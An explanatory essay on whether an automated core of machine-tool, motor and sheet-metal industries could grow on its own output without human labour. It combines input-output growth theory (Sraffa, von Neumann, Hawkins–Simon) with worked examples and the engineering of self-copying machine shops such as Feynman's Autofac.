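# Could automated production of machine tools, motors and sheet metal become an economic core that grows without human labour?

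## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Capital goods are things people use to make other things, such as lathes, electric motors and factory buildings. If machines could do the work that people now do in the industries that make capital goods, those industries might grow without hiring, by making and using more of their own equipment. The core is the small set of industries that would do this. Engineers and economists disagree about how small it could be and how fast it would grow.

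One recent version of the idea comes from *The Economy is a Graph, Not a Pipeline*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 4 January 2026. Its author, who writes as anithite, is a manufacturing engineer with a degree in mechatronics, which combines mechanics, electronics and control software. The sharpest form of the claim appears in the comments, where anithite supposed that within two years language models could design industrial machinery and troubleshoot automation as well as they then seemed on course to write software. Anithite suggested, in the form of a question, that a minimal core could grow independently of labour if that ability were applied to every machine it needs, including machine tools, wire and sheet fabrication, electric motors and many others.

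anithite wrote the post in reply to Boaz Barak's essay *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) and to a broader habit of treating the economy as one long production process. On that view, if machines take over a fraction x of the work, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − x) times its old level, because the remaining work holds everything else back. The post replaces the pipeline with a graph in the mathematician's sense, a network. Each productive process is a point, and lines join it to its suppliers. A group of points can grow by itself so long as it doesn't run short of something that only a slow-growing point supplies. Courts don't have to hear ten times as many lawsuits because steel output has gone up tenfold.

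The post's historical example is the Industrial Revolution, when factories competed with farms for workers until combine harvesters and other machinery freed people from farm work. It shows well how an economy can overcome a shortage, but it is a weaker precedent for growth without labour, since those people went to work in the factories.

### The site in the outback

The post's example is an automated mining and manufacturing complex in the Australian outback. It extracts raw materials and makes equipment, including the equipment for more mining and manufacturing. Its pace depends on the supply of raw materials, the speed of its machines, and the inputs it has to get from outside. It would buy inputs such as semiconductors and rare earths (a group of metals used in strong magnets, among other things). anithite expects it to need little of these per unit of production and calls them "vitamins",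 a term that engineers who study self-copying machines use for parts a system needs but cannot make. The complex would also employ some engineers, lawyers and lobbyists, though few compared with a conventional operation of the same output.

Vitamins cost money, so the site must also sell something. Metals and machinery are the obvious candidates, and anithite gives a reason in the comments to expect buyers. The price of an ordinary manufactured good covers natural resources and wages all along the supply chain. If most of those wages are removed, including those built into the cost of the machines, the price falls towards the cost of raw materials plus any remaining labour. The engineer guesses that prices would drop by 50 to 90 percent. Producers would then have a strong motive to find substitutes for any input that had stayed expensive.

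One commenter doubted that this would lead to much expansion. If the site serves ordinary human demand, it should grow only until another tonne of goods is worth no more than the other uses of the raw materials, and people tend to value each additional good less. anithite answered that manufacturers would want to replace their existing equipment with machines that suit full automation, that armed forces have uses for very large quantities of hardware, and that a company such as Alphabet might want far more self-driving cars than anyone can now build. These customers are plausible, but each sale removes a machine that the site could have used to expand, so it must divide its output between sales that pay for chips and its own growth.

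### Machines that make machines

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts, grinds or forms metal into precise parts. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting edge to make round parts such as shafts. A milling machine moves a spinning cutter across clamped metal to make flat faces, slots and holes. A press squeezes metal into shape. Electric motors, which are mostly copper wire wound around iron, drive nearly all of these machines. Wire mills make the wire by pulling copper rod through a series of ever smaller holes. Rolling mills flatten metal into sheet, which other machines cut, bend and stamp into housings, cabinets and brackets.

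Machine tools, motors and sheet metal can be used to build more of the equipment that makes them. A lathe can turn the shaft of another lathe, whereas the refrigerators made in a refrigerator plant cannot help to build a second plant. Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit had the same limitation as the refrigerator plant, even though few plants have bought so little from outside. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, reports that the complex made and assembled nearly all the parts of its cars, starting from iron ore, coal and limestone. But the cars could not cut metal, so Ford could not have used them to build another River Rouge.

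Most manufacturing output today is consumer goods, anithite notes, and only a small part is machinery to replace or expand production. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has estimated how different a self-expanding economy would be, using American input-output tables, the official statistics that record what each industry buys from every other. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery accounts for 1.1 percent of present output by value, but 17.1 percent in the mix of industries that would grow fastest if the economy reinvested everything and machines did all the work. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Binder warns against reading the shares too literally, because prices would shift as the economy changed shape, but the overall shift towards machinery, construction and metals is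 still clear.

None of this requires humanoid robots. The essay *Toward deep automation* describes factories full of humanoids building more humanoids with their hands as a naive idea of advanced automation. A press that stamps panels for another press makes machine parts without hands.

### Why labour sets the limit today

If the number of factories, trains and mines doubled tomorrow, anithite points out, there would be nobody to run the new ones. A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists gains little from ten more lathes. It can hire machinists away from another workshop, but that doesn't give the country as a whole any more machinists. A commenter added that a steelworker cannot become a linguist overnight, so one trade can be short of workers while others have people to spare.

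A growing economy can make more machines and buildings. Epoch AI, a research institute, argues in its review *Explosive Growth from AI* that labour is probably the only key input that people cannot readily increase in step with the economy, so population growth limits economic growth. Better equipment also makes economies grow by letting each worker produce more, but anithite argues that such gains only weaken output's dependence on workers and never end it.

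The same constraint also affects how much of their output people reinvest. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, observes that the economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and that most of the reinvestment only replaces worn-out capital. He explains that extra factories would stand empty because there would be no one to staff them. This can't be the only reason, since people also consume because they like to, but it does explain why nobody today builds machine tools as fast as the existing ones would allow.

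### Older versions of the idea

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed a "universal constructor", a pattern on a grid of simple cells that could build a copy of itself; Arthur Burks completed and published the work in 1966. Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac" brought self-copying factories into fiction. In 1956 Edward Moore described "artificial living plants" and advised their future designers to use as few different materials as possible. NASA's 1980 study of a self-replicating factory on the Moon turned the idea into a design procedure, in which designers compare every part the factory contains with what it can make, add a machine wherever there is a gap, and then look for gaps the new machine creates. In 1981 Freitas, who co-edited that study, described a lunar factory that could build both new production machinery and the machines to make new machines. In 2024 Carl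 Feynman reused Dick's title in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, as the name for a machine shop in a one-metre box that would copy itself from steel and a small kit of other parts.

### Three claims that often run together

People who talk about self-expanding industry may mean growth without more workers, growth with no workers, or growth with no outside inputs. The evidence can be good for one of these and poor for another.

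Growth without more workers means that output rises while the headcount stays the same. The Australian site fits this description, or nearly does, since it keeps some staff. The condition is demanding because after ten doublings a core has 1,024 times as many machines, so each person must look after about a thousand times as many as before. Feynman saw the same problem in his own design, where the human help each copy receives has to shrink exponentially as the number of copies grows exponentially.

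Growth with no workers is a stricter standard, because every job must be automated. A plant that needs an electrician once a month does not meet it, although the plant might expand for years before electricians became scarce. Economists tend to study this version because it is simpler to model. Trammell and Korinek, for instance, find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Their finding assumes full automation and does not address whether it can be achieved.

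Growth with no outside inputs is about materials and parts rather than payrolls. Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its own inputs that a productive system makes, measured by mass, value or number of parts. Under Freitas and Merkle's test, a factory has full closure if it can produce everything it consists of and everything it needs. They apply the test to matter, energy and information, with information including control of the whole process. A system that falls short on any of the three stops copying itself when the missing item stops arriving.

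Whether a system needs workers is a separate question from whether it needs outside inputs. The factories of the United States can together make more factories, and they do it with millions of employees. Freitas and Merkle would call a manufacturing economy that makes all of its own structure self-replicating, whether people or computers control it. Feynman's box, by contrast, has no machinist inside but cannot make its own electronics.

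The two questions overlap in one respect, because a core that employs no one can still depend on a great deal of human labour through the goods it buys. For example, people designed the chip that arrives at the outback site, ran the plant that made it and built that plant's equipment. Their hours all count towards the chip's labour content, which is the human work in a product, including the work in all its inputs. How much this dependence matters depends on how fast the core's purchases have to grow and whether suppliers can keep up.

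Binder avoids the problem of outside suppliers by including them in the automated sector. This sector makes its own robots and chips and takes nothing from the non-automated economy, so it has no workers and no outside inputs except natural resources. He bases it on tables for a whole national economy, covering 402 industries. His calculation therefore supports the idea that a complete industrial economy could expand quickly once machines did all the work. It doesn't show whether a much smaller core could do the same while buying its chips from people, which is the question anithite raised.

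### How the idea could fail

anithite names several conditions under which the expansion would not happen or would happen much more slowly. AI progress might hit a wall. It might continue and still not carry over to manufacturing, a possibility that the engineer rejects on the strength of personal experience in industry and with current AI. Part of that experience is having seen equipment that companies built in-house for a small fraction of the vendors' price, and that was simpler and more reliable as well. This suggests that a lot of industrial machinery is badly designed and that competent design would pay. It is thinner evidence that AI will supply the competence.

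Governments could also put up barriers, but anithite thinks these would matter only if every country had them, since otherwise the factories would be built elsewhere. The last obstacle on the list is patents, because owners of some critical technology might refuse to license it. Builders could then usually fall back on older, less efficient methods whose patents have expired.

The hardest objection in the comments is about the graph itself. One reader argued that nearly every industry sits within a few steps of steel, concrete and copper wire, so a self-sufficient site would have to be about as large and varied as the economy of a big country. In reply, anithite agreed that splitting off a separate core is hard and that the necessary network is very large, though still much smaller than present-day manufacturing with all its consumer goods. The engineer also accepted that the 1/(1 − x) ceiling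 would hold at first, giving way only later as the core made more of the things it had been buying.

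## When can a group of industries grow on its own output?

A group of industries can grow on its own output if it makes more than it uses up. How fast it grows depends on how much it has left over and how much equipment it must add to produce more. The reasoning is mostly bookkeeping, and economists and mathematicians worked out the details between the 1930s and the 1960s.

### Wheat and iron

In his 1960 book *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities*, the Italian economist Piero Sraffa imagined an economy that makes only wheat and iron. Each year its farms use 280 quarters of wheat (a quarter is an old measure of grain) and 12 tons of iron to grow 400 quarters of wheat. Its ironworks use 120 quarters of wheat and 8 tons of iron to make 20 tons of iron. These inputs include what the workers need to live on. Together the two industries use 400 quarters of wheat and 20 tons of iron,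 which is exactly what they make, so they can keep producing the same amounts each year but cannot grow.

Now suppose the farms harvest 575 quarters of wheat from the same inputs, which leaves a surplus of 175 quarters. Ronald Meek calculates in *Mr. Sraffa's Rehabilitation of Classical Economics* that if a ton of iron trades for 15 quarters of wheat, both industries earn a profit of 25 percent on their inputs.

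Even so, this economy cannot expand in its current proportions, because it uses all 20 tons of iron it makes each year. If the farms shrink to two-thirds of their size, they use 186⅔ quarters of wheat and 8 tons of iron to grow 383⅓ quarters of wheat. The two industries together then use 306⅔ quarters and 16 tons, and make 383⅓ quarters and 20 tons. That is 25 percent more of each good than they used, so both industries can be 25 percent larger the next year. No other mix can sustain faster growth, because the economy would run short of iron with more farming and short of wheat with less.

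This rescaling assumes that a farm two-thirds the size needs two-thirds of the inputs, which economists call constant returns to scale. Meek explains that Sraffa avoided the assumption by studying an economy whose scale never changes. Anyone studying growth needs some assumption about how inputs change with scale.

### Von Neumann's model

The growth rate in the best mix was 25 percent, the same as the profit rate. John von Neumann had already proved that the two must be equal. He presented the proof at Princeton in 1932 and published it in English as von Neumann (1945), *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. In his model, industries make any number of goods from one another, in any number of ways. He showed that such an economy has a single fastest rate of expansion at which all the proportions stay the same, and that this rate equals the rate of interest. It is called the maximum self-growth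 rate, or von Neumann growth rate.

In any mix of industries, the good with the lowest ratio of output to the amount the industries use limits the growth of the rest, which is why a fastest rate exists. In Sraffa's original mix, the ratios are 1.44 for wheat and 1 for iron. Shifting production from wheat to iron raises the iron ratio and lowers the wheat ratio until both are 1.25.

The proof does not guarantee that an economy can grow. Von Neumann noted that the expansion factor could be 1, in which case the industries only replace what they use, or less than 1, in which case they shrink.

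He also assumed that labour and natural resources could expand without limit, that workers consumed only necessities, and that everything else went back into production. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, find the same ideas in Adam Smith and David Ricardo, who treated the workforce as something the economy produces. In their account, when industry made more of the goods workers live on, the number of workers rose to match.

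Human workers cannot really multiply in step with industry, but machines that did their jobs could. Automation would therefore bring a real economy closer to von Neumann's model, though it would not make his assumption about natural resources more realistic.

### The growth equation

The farms use up their seed within the year, but a lathe lasts for many years. A model of industrial growth must therefore keep track of two things, the materials that an industry uses up and the equipment that it has to own. Four symbols are enough to describe them:

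- x is the list of yearly outputs, one number for each industry.
- A is a table of the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the steel and copper that go into a motor.
- B is a table of the capital stock that each industry needs per unit of yearly output, such as presses and buildings.
- d is the wear rate, the share of the capital stock that wears out each year.

If every industry grows at the same yearly rate g, its capital stock must grow at that rate too. The industries therefore have to supply materials (Ax), replacements for worn-out capital (dBx) and additional capital (gBx). If they reinvest everything, these three uses take up the whole output:

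x = Ax + (g + d)Bx

For a single industry, A and B are two numbers, a and b, and the equation becomes g = (1 − a − db)/b. The growth rate is what remains of each unit of output after replacing used materials and worn-out capital, divided by the capital needed to make another unit.

David Hawkins, a philosopher who had written the secret history of the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, published an early version of the equation in 1948. As Parys (2021) recounts in *David Hawkins and the making of the Hawkins-Simon conditions*, Hawkins's article came out before the work on the subject by Wassily Leontief, the economist best known for input-output tables. Leontief wrote to Hawkins to say that Hawkins had scooped him.

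With several industries, the equation has to balance for every good at once. The combined table A + (g + d)B lists everything that a unit of each industry's output requires when the economy grows at rate g. Multiplying this table by the list of outputs gives the total requirement for each good. If g is low, some mix of industry sizes leaves a surplus of every good, so the economy could grow faster. If g is too high, no mix meets the requirements. At the highest feasible rate, the output of every good exactly equals the requirement for it.

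A list is an eigenvector of a table if multiplying it by the table only rescales it, and the scaling factor is called the eigenvalue. At the highest feasible rate, the requirements equal the outputs, so x is an eigenvector of the combined table with an eigenvalue of 1. The equation can also be written as (I − A − dB)x = gBx, where I is the table that leaves every list unchanged. In this form g itself is the eigenvalue, called a "generalised" eigenvalue because there is a table on each side. The eigenvector x fixes the proportions of the industries but not their overall size, just as the best mix of wheat and iron was a ratio.

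Equations like this usually have several solutions. Sraffa's example has a second one, with a profit rate of 1,050 percent. *Ch. 2. Production with a Surplus* (2013), a set of online notes on his book, rejects it because people would have to trade wheat for a negative quantity of iron. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one solution has a positive size for every industry, provided that the tables have no negative entries and each industry depends on all the others, directly or indirectly. Binder's estimate of the mix of industries in a self-expanding economy comes from an eigenvector of this kind.

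Binder's equation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses separate wear rates for different assets, because equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and structures only 2 to 4 percent. Otherwise, its basic form makes the same simplifications as the equation above, including the assumption that a new factory is useful as soon as its materials arrive.

Fast growth also changes which machines are worth having. In the equation, each dollar of capital requires g + d dollars of output a year, where g is the growth rate and d is the rate of wear. With 10 percent wear, a machine that costs an extra dollar requires an extra 12.5 cents of output a year in an economy growing at 2.5 percent, and 50 cents in one growing at 40 percent. If the machine saves 20 cents of electricity a year, it is worth the extra dollar in the slow economy but not in the fast one. A fast-growing core should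 therefore use cheaper machines, even if they waste some energy or material.

Nikaido (2018), in *Hawkins–Simon Conditions*, describes the standard input-output system as one in which each industry makes a single good from inputs in fixed proportions, with constant returns to scale. Assuming fixed proportions tends to make the calculated growth rate too low, because real producers can replace a scarce material with a plentiful one. Von Neumann allowed for some of this substitution by listing several ways to make each good. Assuming constant returns could make the calculated rate too low or too high, since large plants are often more efficient but large mines often have to dig poorer ore.

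### The surplus test

A group of industries can grow on its own output only if it produces a surplus. A steelworks that uses 1.1 tons of steel to make each ton will run out of steel. For two industries to produce a surplus, each must use less than one unit of its own good per unit of output. The product of the amounts they have left per unit must also be greater than the product of the amounts they need from each other per unit.

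In Sraffa's example with a harvest of 400 quarters, the farms use 0.7 quarters of wheat for each quarter they grow, leaving 0.3, and the ironworks use 0.4 tons of iron for each ton they make, leaving 0.6. Multiplying these remainders gives 0.18. The farms also use 0.03 tons of iron per quarter of wheat, and the ironworks use 6 quarters of wheat per ton of iron. Multiplying these two numbers also gives 0.18, so the economy produces just enough to replace what it uses. With the larger harvest, the first result rises to 0.31 and the second falls to 0.13, so the economy has a surplus.

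The general version is the Hawkins–Simon condition, which Hawkins and Herbert Simon published in 1949 to correct a mathematical error in Hawkins's 1948 article. Any group of industries must be able to meet "their own internal demands upon each other," as Hawkins put it in a letter that Parys quotes. Mathematically, all the "principal minors" of I − A must be positive. These are numbers calculated from the table for every possible subgroup of industries.

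The condition must hold for every group of industries in the core. If motor factories and wire mills together used more motors and wire than they made, even an excellent lathe factory could not make the core grow on its own output unless it changed how the other two work, for example by supplying machines that waste less wire.

In his 1964 book *The Language of Nature*, Hawkins described another form of the test, which counts how much of a good goes into making one unit of itself, including the amounts used to make its other inputs. In Sraffa's economy without a surplus, making a ton of iron takes 0.4 tons of iron directly and another 0.6 tons through the wheat, for a total of one ton. With the larger harvest, the total falls to 0.64 tons. For durable machines, the count must also include wear, which means applying the test to A + dB. A set of machine tools passes if, over its working life,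 it can make more than one new set along with everything else that the new set requires.

Whole industrial economies can easily grow on their own output, since they have grown for generations while feeding their workers. A small core might not be able to, because it must also trade away some of its output for the inputs it doesn't make.

### Which goods affect the growth rate?

Some goods have no effect on how fast an economy can grow. Sraffa called a good "basic" if it enters into the production of every other good, directly or indirectly (discussed in Roncaglia 2009, *Basic and Non-Basic Products*). Steel and electricity are basic in a modern economy, but perfume is not. If perfumers found a way to make twice as much from the same inputs, the price of perfume would halve and nothing else would change. The same improvement in steelmaking would make every good cheaper to produce, and the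 whole economy could grow faster.

Whether workers' food is a basic good depends on how wages are treated. If wages cover only what workers need to live, food is an input to production, like fuel for an engine, and is therefore basic. Sraffa later counted the whole wage as a share of the surplus instead. According to the notes in *Ch. 2. Production with a Surplus*, he saw that this made necessities non-basic goods even though production still depended on them.

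If machines did all the work, food, clothing and most housing would no longer be basic goods. Making steel would no longer require bread for steelworkers, so a poor harvest would have little effect on how fast steelworks could expand. Robots and computing would become basic goods, along with everything needed to make and run them, so an automated economy may depend more heavily on chips than the present one does. If every machine tool has an electronic controller, chips are basic to the core even if the core cannot make them.

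Adolph Lowe, an economist at the New School in New York, argued in *Structural Analysis of Real Capital Formation* (1955) that machine tools are special among capital goods because they reproduce physically, much as plants and animals do. Together with labour and natural resources, they can make other equipment "as well as their own kind." Lowe was responding to economists who described production as a line from labour and natural resources, through tools, to finished goods. Tracing a lathe back along that line never leads to a starting point, because each lathe was made using an earlier one.

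Lowe therefore called the equipment that makes equipment the bottleneck of any rapid expansion. His formulas also imply that this group can be tiny in an economy that isn't growing. If every industry owned 80 cents of equipment per dollar of finished output, and a tenth of it wore out each year, only about 0.6 percent of finished output would be equipment for making equipment. If such an economy suddenly had to grow fast, it would have very few of the machines it needed most. At any given time, each of them could either help to make more of its own kind or make equipment for other industries.

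Lowe makes a good case that a core needs machine tools, but this does not show that it needs little else. However many lathes a core has, for example, it needs steel to make more. Lowe himself included labour and natural resources in the process, and he acknowledged that some products, such as coal and steel, belong to more than one of his groups.

### A worked example

In an invented example, three industries make machine tools, motors and sheet metal, and all three have the same costs. For each dollar of yearly output, an industry uses up 50 cents of core goods and 10 cents of inputs bought from outside the core, and pays 30 cents in wages. It also needs 80 cents of capital, of which 10 percent wears out each year, so replacements cost 8 cents. That leaves 2 cents to invest. Since another dollar of yearly output requires 80 cents of capital, the core can grow by 2/80, or 2.5 percent, a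 year.

The table gives this case and three variations. All amounts are per dollar of yearly output.

| Case | Core goods used up | Bought-in inputs | Wages | Wear | Left to invest | Capital needed | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With wages | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.08 | $0.02 | $0.80 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Without wages | $0.50 | $0.10 | 0 | $0.08 | $0.32 | $0.80 | 40% | 1.7 years |
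| Without wages, with robots | $0.50 | $0.10 | 0 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $1.00 | 30% | 2.3 years |
| Without wages or robots, bought-in inputs at four times the price | $0.50 | $0.40 | 0 | $0.08 | $0.02 | $0.80 | 2.5% | 28 years |

The example doesn't specify how the 50 cents of core goods is split among machine tools, motors and sheet metal. The split would change the relative sizes of the three industries but not the growth rate, because each industry earns the same return on its capital at these prices, and by von Neumann's result the growth rate must equal that return.

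Removing wages makes growth sixteen times faster, even though they are less than a third of costs. Much of that increase comes from how little the industries have left to invest at the start. If they used up only 40 cents of core goods, removing wages would raise growth from 15 to 52.5 percent, or 3.5 times as fast. In both cases growth rises by 37.5 percentage points, because 30 cents of wages becomes 30 cents of investment on 80 cents of capital.

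The robots in the third row cost 20 cents per dollar of yearly output. They slow growth because the core has to replace them as they wear out and make more of them to expand. Growth is still far above 2.5 percent because the robots do work that used to cost 30 cents every year.

In the last row, inputs are more expensive, so the extra 30 cents goes to suppliers instead of machinists and the core grows no faster than it did with workers. Each additional cent spent on purchased inputs lowers growth by 1.25 percentage points, and growth stops when those inputs reach 4.2 times their original price. When the robots are included, growth stops at four times the original price.

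Growth depends on the price of bought-in inputs relative to the goods that the core sells, and this relative price could quadruple even if the inputs themselves became no more expensive. If automation cut the prices of core goods by 75 percent, which is within the range that anithite guessed, and chip prices stayed the same, the core would have to sell four times as many machines to buy each chip. A 50 percent fall would be much less serious and would leave growth at 27.5 percent.

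### When paying more does not bring more

So far, the core could always buy more inputs if it paid for them, and slightly higher input prices slowed its growth only slightly. Under a quantity limit, however, paying more for an input does not make its supply grow faster.

In the models that Kurz and Salvadori describe, growth can be limited only by something the economy needs and cannot make more of. The classical example is land. In an 1814 letter they quote, Ricardo wrote that profits would never fall if each addition to capital could "tack a piece of fresh fertile land to our Island."

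Suppose the invented core that grows at 40 percent a year needs a fixed amount of an essential input for each unit of output, and the world supply of that input grows by 10 percent a year. If the core starts out using 1 percent of the supply, it can grow at full speed for about 15 years, by which time it is more than 460 times its original size. If it starts at 10 percent, it reaches the limit in less than 8 years, after growing about 21-fold. From then on it cannot grow faster than 10 percent a year, which means doubling about every 7 years. These times assume that the core can outbid every other user; otherwise it reaches the limit sooner.

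The 10 percent limit does not depend on the input's share of costs. An input that costs a tenth of a cent per dollar of output imposes the same limit as one that costs 10 cents. A table of costs is therefore a poor guide to quantity limits, because the input that eventually holds the core back may be too cheap to stand out.

In a market, the shortage would still raise the input's price. If the scarce input accounts for all 10 cents of the core's outside purchases, buyers would bid its price up to 3.4 times the old level. At that price, the core would have 8 cents left to invest, enough to grow by only 10 percent. If the input accounts for just a tenth of a cent, its price would have to rise about 240-fold to have the same effect. Long before that, suppliers would be trying to build more capacity and engineers would be looking for substitutes. For manufactured inputs, the limit therefore depends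 mostly on how quickly suppliers and engineers can respond.

Labour can limit growth through both its cost and its supply. In the first row of the table, wages take 30 cents of each dollar, and even the 2.5 percent growth rate assumes that the core can keep hiring 2.5 percent more workers a year at the same wage. Automation could remove nearly all of the labour cost, but the supply of workers would still limit growth if some indispensable task needed a fixed amount of human time per machine.

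When the supply of an input limits the core's growth, the core can use less of that input per unit of output. Cutting the amount by 5 percent a year would let it grow by 15 percent a year instead of 10. It can also start making the input itself, which removes the limit but may require a lot of capital. Suppose that making all its bought-in inputs raised the core's capital from 80 cents to $1.20 per dollar of output, and its use of core goods from 50 to 60 cents. It would then grow by about 23 percent a year, doubling every 3 years. That is slower than the 40 percent it managed before supply became a limit, but more than twice the 10 percent it could manage under that limit.

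## Can machine tools, motors and sheet-metal machines make one another?

Machine tools, motors and metal-forming machines can make most of one another's metal parts. They cannot make the raw materials, and a few parts, such as strong magnets and carbide cutters, need quite different processes. It is much less clear how long the set would take to copy itself without specialised factories to supply its bearings, wire and motor cores, and the surplus test depends on that time.

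In a report that Freitas and Merkle reprint, William Bradley, an engineer consulting for NASA in 1980, applied a part-by-part check like the one in NASA's lunar factory study to an ordinary machine shop. A shop that can make all its own parts, including jigs and fixtures, can copy itself if it has materials, energy and someone to run it. Bradley had visited the Sprout-Waldron company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, which built farm and paper-making machinery and repaired its own lathes, mills and presses. He thought the company could duplicate itself with human help, except perhaps for the foundry.

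### The parts of a lathe

The heaviest part of a lathe or mill is the bed, the frame that keeps the other parts aligned. Foundries usually cast it in iron, which absorbs vibration well, and a milling machine then flattens the surfaces that need to be flat. A core with no foundry has to buy the casting or weld a bed from thick steel plate. Welded beds vibrate more, though builders can fill them with concrete to reduce the vibration.

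Guideways are the straight rails along which the tool or the workpiece slides. A mill roughs them out, and a grinder or a person working slowly with a scraper finishes them. Any crookedness in them passes into the parts the machine makes, including the guideways of the next machine. When a reader asked how much precision each generation of self-copying machines would lose, Feynman replied that toolmakers worked out between 1750 and 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones, and that each generation could repeat a little of that work.

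One such method makes flat plates in sets of three. The worker rubs two plates together with abrasive between them, changing the pairing repeatedly. Two plates can fit each other perfectly if one is hollow and the other domed, but three plates fit in every pairing only if all of them are flat. So precision need not decline from copy to copy, but maintaining it takes slow, careful work.

The spindle is the rotating shaft that holds the cutter or the workpiece. A lathe turns it from steel bar, a furnace hardens it, and a grinder brings it to its final diameter. The spindle usually runs on hardened steel balls between two rings. A lathe and grinder can make the rings. A press forms the balls by squeezing short pieces of wire into rough spheres, which then roll between grooved grinding plates until they are almost perfectly round. A shop could avoid balls by running the shaft on a film of oil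 inside a bronze sleeve, though this creates more friction.

Long screws move the sliding parts of machine tools. A lathe cuts a new screw by moving its tool along a rotating bar at a rate set by the lathe's own screw, so any error in that screw carries over to the new one unless someone measures and corrects it.

Cutting tools are harder to make. Most shops cut steel with tungsten carbide, which manufacturers press from powder and bake at about 1,400 degrees Celsius. When a commenter pointed out that cutters wear out and are a major cost, Feynman proposed high-speed steel, which a shop can soften, reshape and harden again. Other readers answered that this steel needs uncommon metals and is finicky to work with. It also typically cuts steel at roughly a quarter of the speed of carbide.

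In Bradley's inventory, the shop still depended on outside supplies of steel stock, abrasives, power, motors or drive belts, furnace heating and computer chips. The metalwork itself is quite feasible. Freitas and Merkle note that people have built lathes, drill presses and milling machines using simpler tools.

### Motors, wire and sheet

Most of a motor is metalwork too. Its core is a stack of thin steel plates, called laminations, with slots for the wire. A solid core would waste energy because the changing magnetic field would drive currents through it. Factories punch the plates out of sheet on fast presses. One of Feynman's readers observed that a small shop could mill each plate separately, but this would take far too long and waste a lot of good steel as chips. Feynman agreed that milling them would be madness, and pointed to the sheet-rolling machine in his design.

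Rolling produces sheet but does not cut slots, so rolling alone is not a complete answer. A press that punched one slot at a time could finish the job. If a shop needs 20 motors, each with 90 plates of 12 slots, the press must make 21,600 strokes. At ten seconds each, that takes 60 hours, which is tolerable if copying the whole shop takes weeks. Each stroke would need around 300 kilograms of force for sheet a third of a millimetre thick, so the press should have its own motor instead of the lever that Feynman planned for a small robot to pull.

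The windings need copper wire, which is made by pulling copper through a tapered hole in a hard block called a die. Another commenter, who had worked in automated machining, challenged readers to make a die on a lathe or mill. Factories use carbide or diamond dies. Spark erosion, which uses electrical discharges to remove metal of any hardness, can shape the carbide ones, and this commenter considered it unavoidable for many jobs. But craftsmen drew copper wire through hardened steel plates for centuries. A core could also use steel dies, though it would have to replace them more often.

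Motor wire also has a thin coat of plastic enamel, which comes from a chemical plant. Feynman believes that flexible insulation is the only part of his design that has to be plastic. Early motor builders wrapped their wire in cotton, but cotton takes up room in the slots, so less copper fits and the motor is weaker. The remaining work is easier, since a lathe can turn the shaft and, with an attachment, wind the coils.

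A rolling mill squeezes plate between hardened steel rolls, which a lathe and grinder can make. Wide sheet needs wide rolls, which must also be thick or they bend in the middle. Feynman avoids large rolls by making strips about a metre long and a few centimetres wide, which overlap like shingles to form walls and machine covers. A bending brake folds sheet along a line, and a punch pushes it through a matching hole in a die. Mills and grinders can make both tools from steel that a furnace then hardens. The furnace needs a heat-resistant clay lining and heating wire of a special alloy, neither of which a machine shop makes.

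### Doing without rare-earth magnets and copper

The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, a rare earth. Manufacturers make them by grinding an alloy to powder, pressing it in a magnetic field, baking it, and magnetising it with a brief, very large current. Feynman expected to need these magnets, but a commenter pointed out that his motors might not need permanent magnets. Engineers have several ways to build motors without them, and a way to replace the copper in motors.

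| Substitute | What it avoids | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrite magnets, made mostly of iron oxide | Rare earths | About a third of the magnetic field, so the motor must be larger for the same turning force |
| Induction motor, in which the coils create currents in metal bars on the rotor | All permanent magnets | Heavier, and usually a few percentage points less efficient |
| Switched reluctance motor, in which the coils pull on a toothed steel rotor | Permanent magnets and rotor windings | Noise, uneven turning force and a need for electronic switching |
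| Aluminium windings | Copper | Wire with 1.6 times the cross-section for the same resistance, and joints that are harder to make well |

None of these penalties matters much in a machine bolted to the floor, and induction motors already drive a large share of the world's pumps, fans and machine tools. Aluminium wire weighs about half as much as copper wire of the same resistance, but takes up more space. The penalties matter more in robot arms, because each joint has to lift the motors further along the arm. A core could therefore keep its rare-earth magnets for robots and use induction motors for nearly everything else.

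### A machine shop in a one-metre box

Feynman's Autofac puts most of these processes in a metal shed one metre on each side. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* lists its contents:

- a robot 30 centimetres tall, with two arms and a mobile base
- a computer-controlled mill that moves in three directions, and a lathe that moves in two
- a tool grinder, with an attachment for making ball bearings
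- lathe attachments for winding motors and rolling screw threads
- an oven for hardening steel
- a hand-operated rotary axis for cutting gears
- machines for drawing wire and rolling sheet
- an arbor press, which uses a long lever to push parts together
- a set of precision hand tools

The Autofac weighs about 50 kilograms and takes in 60 kilograms of supplies for each copy. The other 10 kilograms leave as scrap and used lubricant. By weight, the supplies are 92 percent steel and 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid. The remaining 2 percent, about 1.2 kilograms, has to cover copper wire, furnace clay, grinding wheels, abrasive powder, insulation, paint and all the electronics. The Autofac avoids the foundry problem because some of the steel arrives as castings.

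Feynman estimated the copying time by taking the price of a full-size machine shop, subtracting the cost of the steel, and treating the rest as wages. This gave about one year of work for one machinist. He asked a professional machinist, who agreed with the estimate. Feynman calls this weak evidence that the figure is not wildly off.

He then corrected the one-year figure for three differences. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of normal size, which should cut the time to a fifth. It runs day and night, which cuts the time to a quarter. Its robot is clumsier than a person, so he doubled the time. Multiplying a year by 1/5, 1/4 and 2 gives a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

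The correction for continuous running is sound if breakdowns are rare, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time machinist works about 2,000. Feynman gives no measurement to support the doubling for clumsiness.

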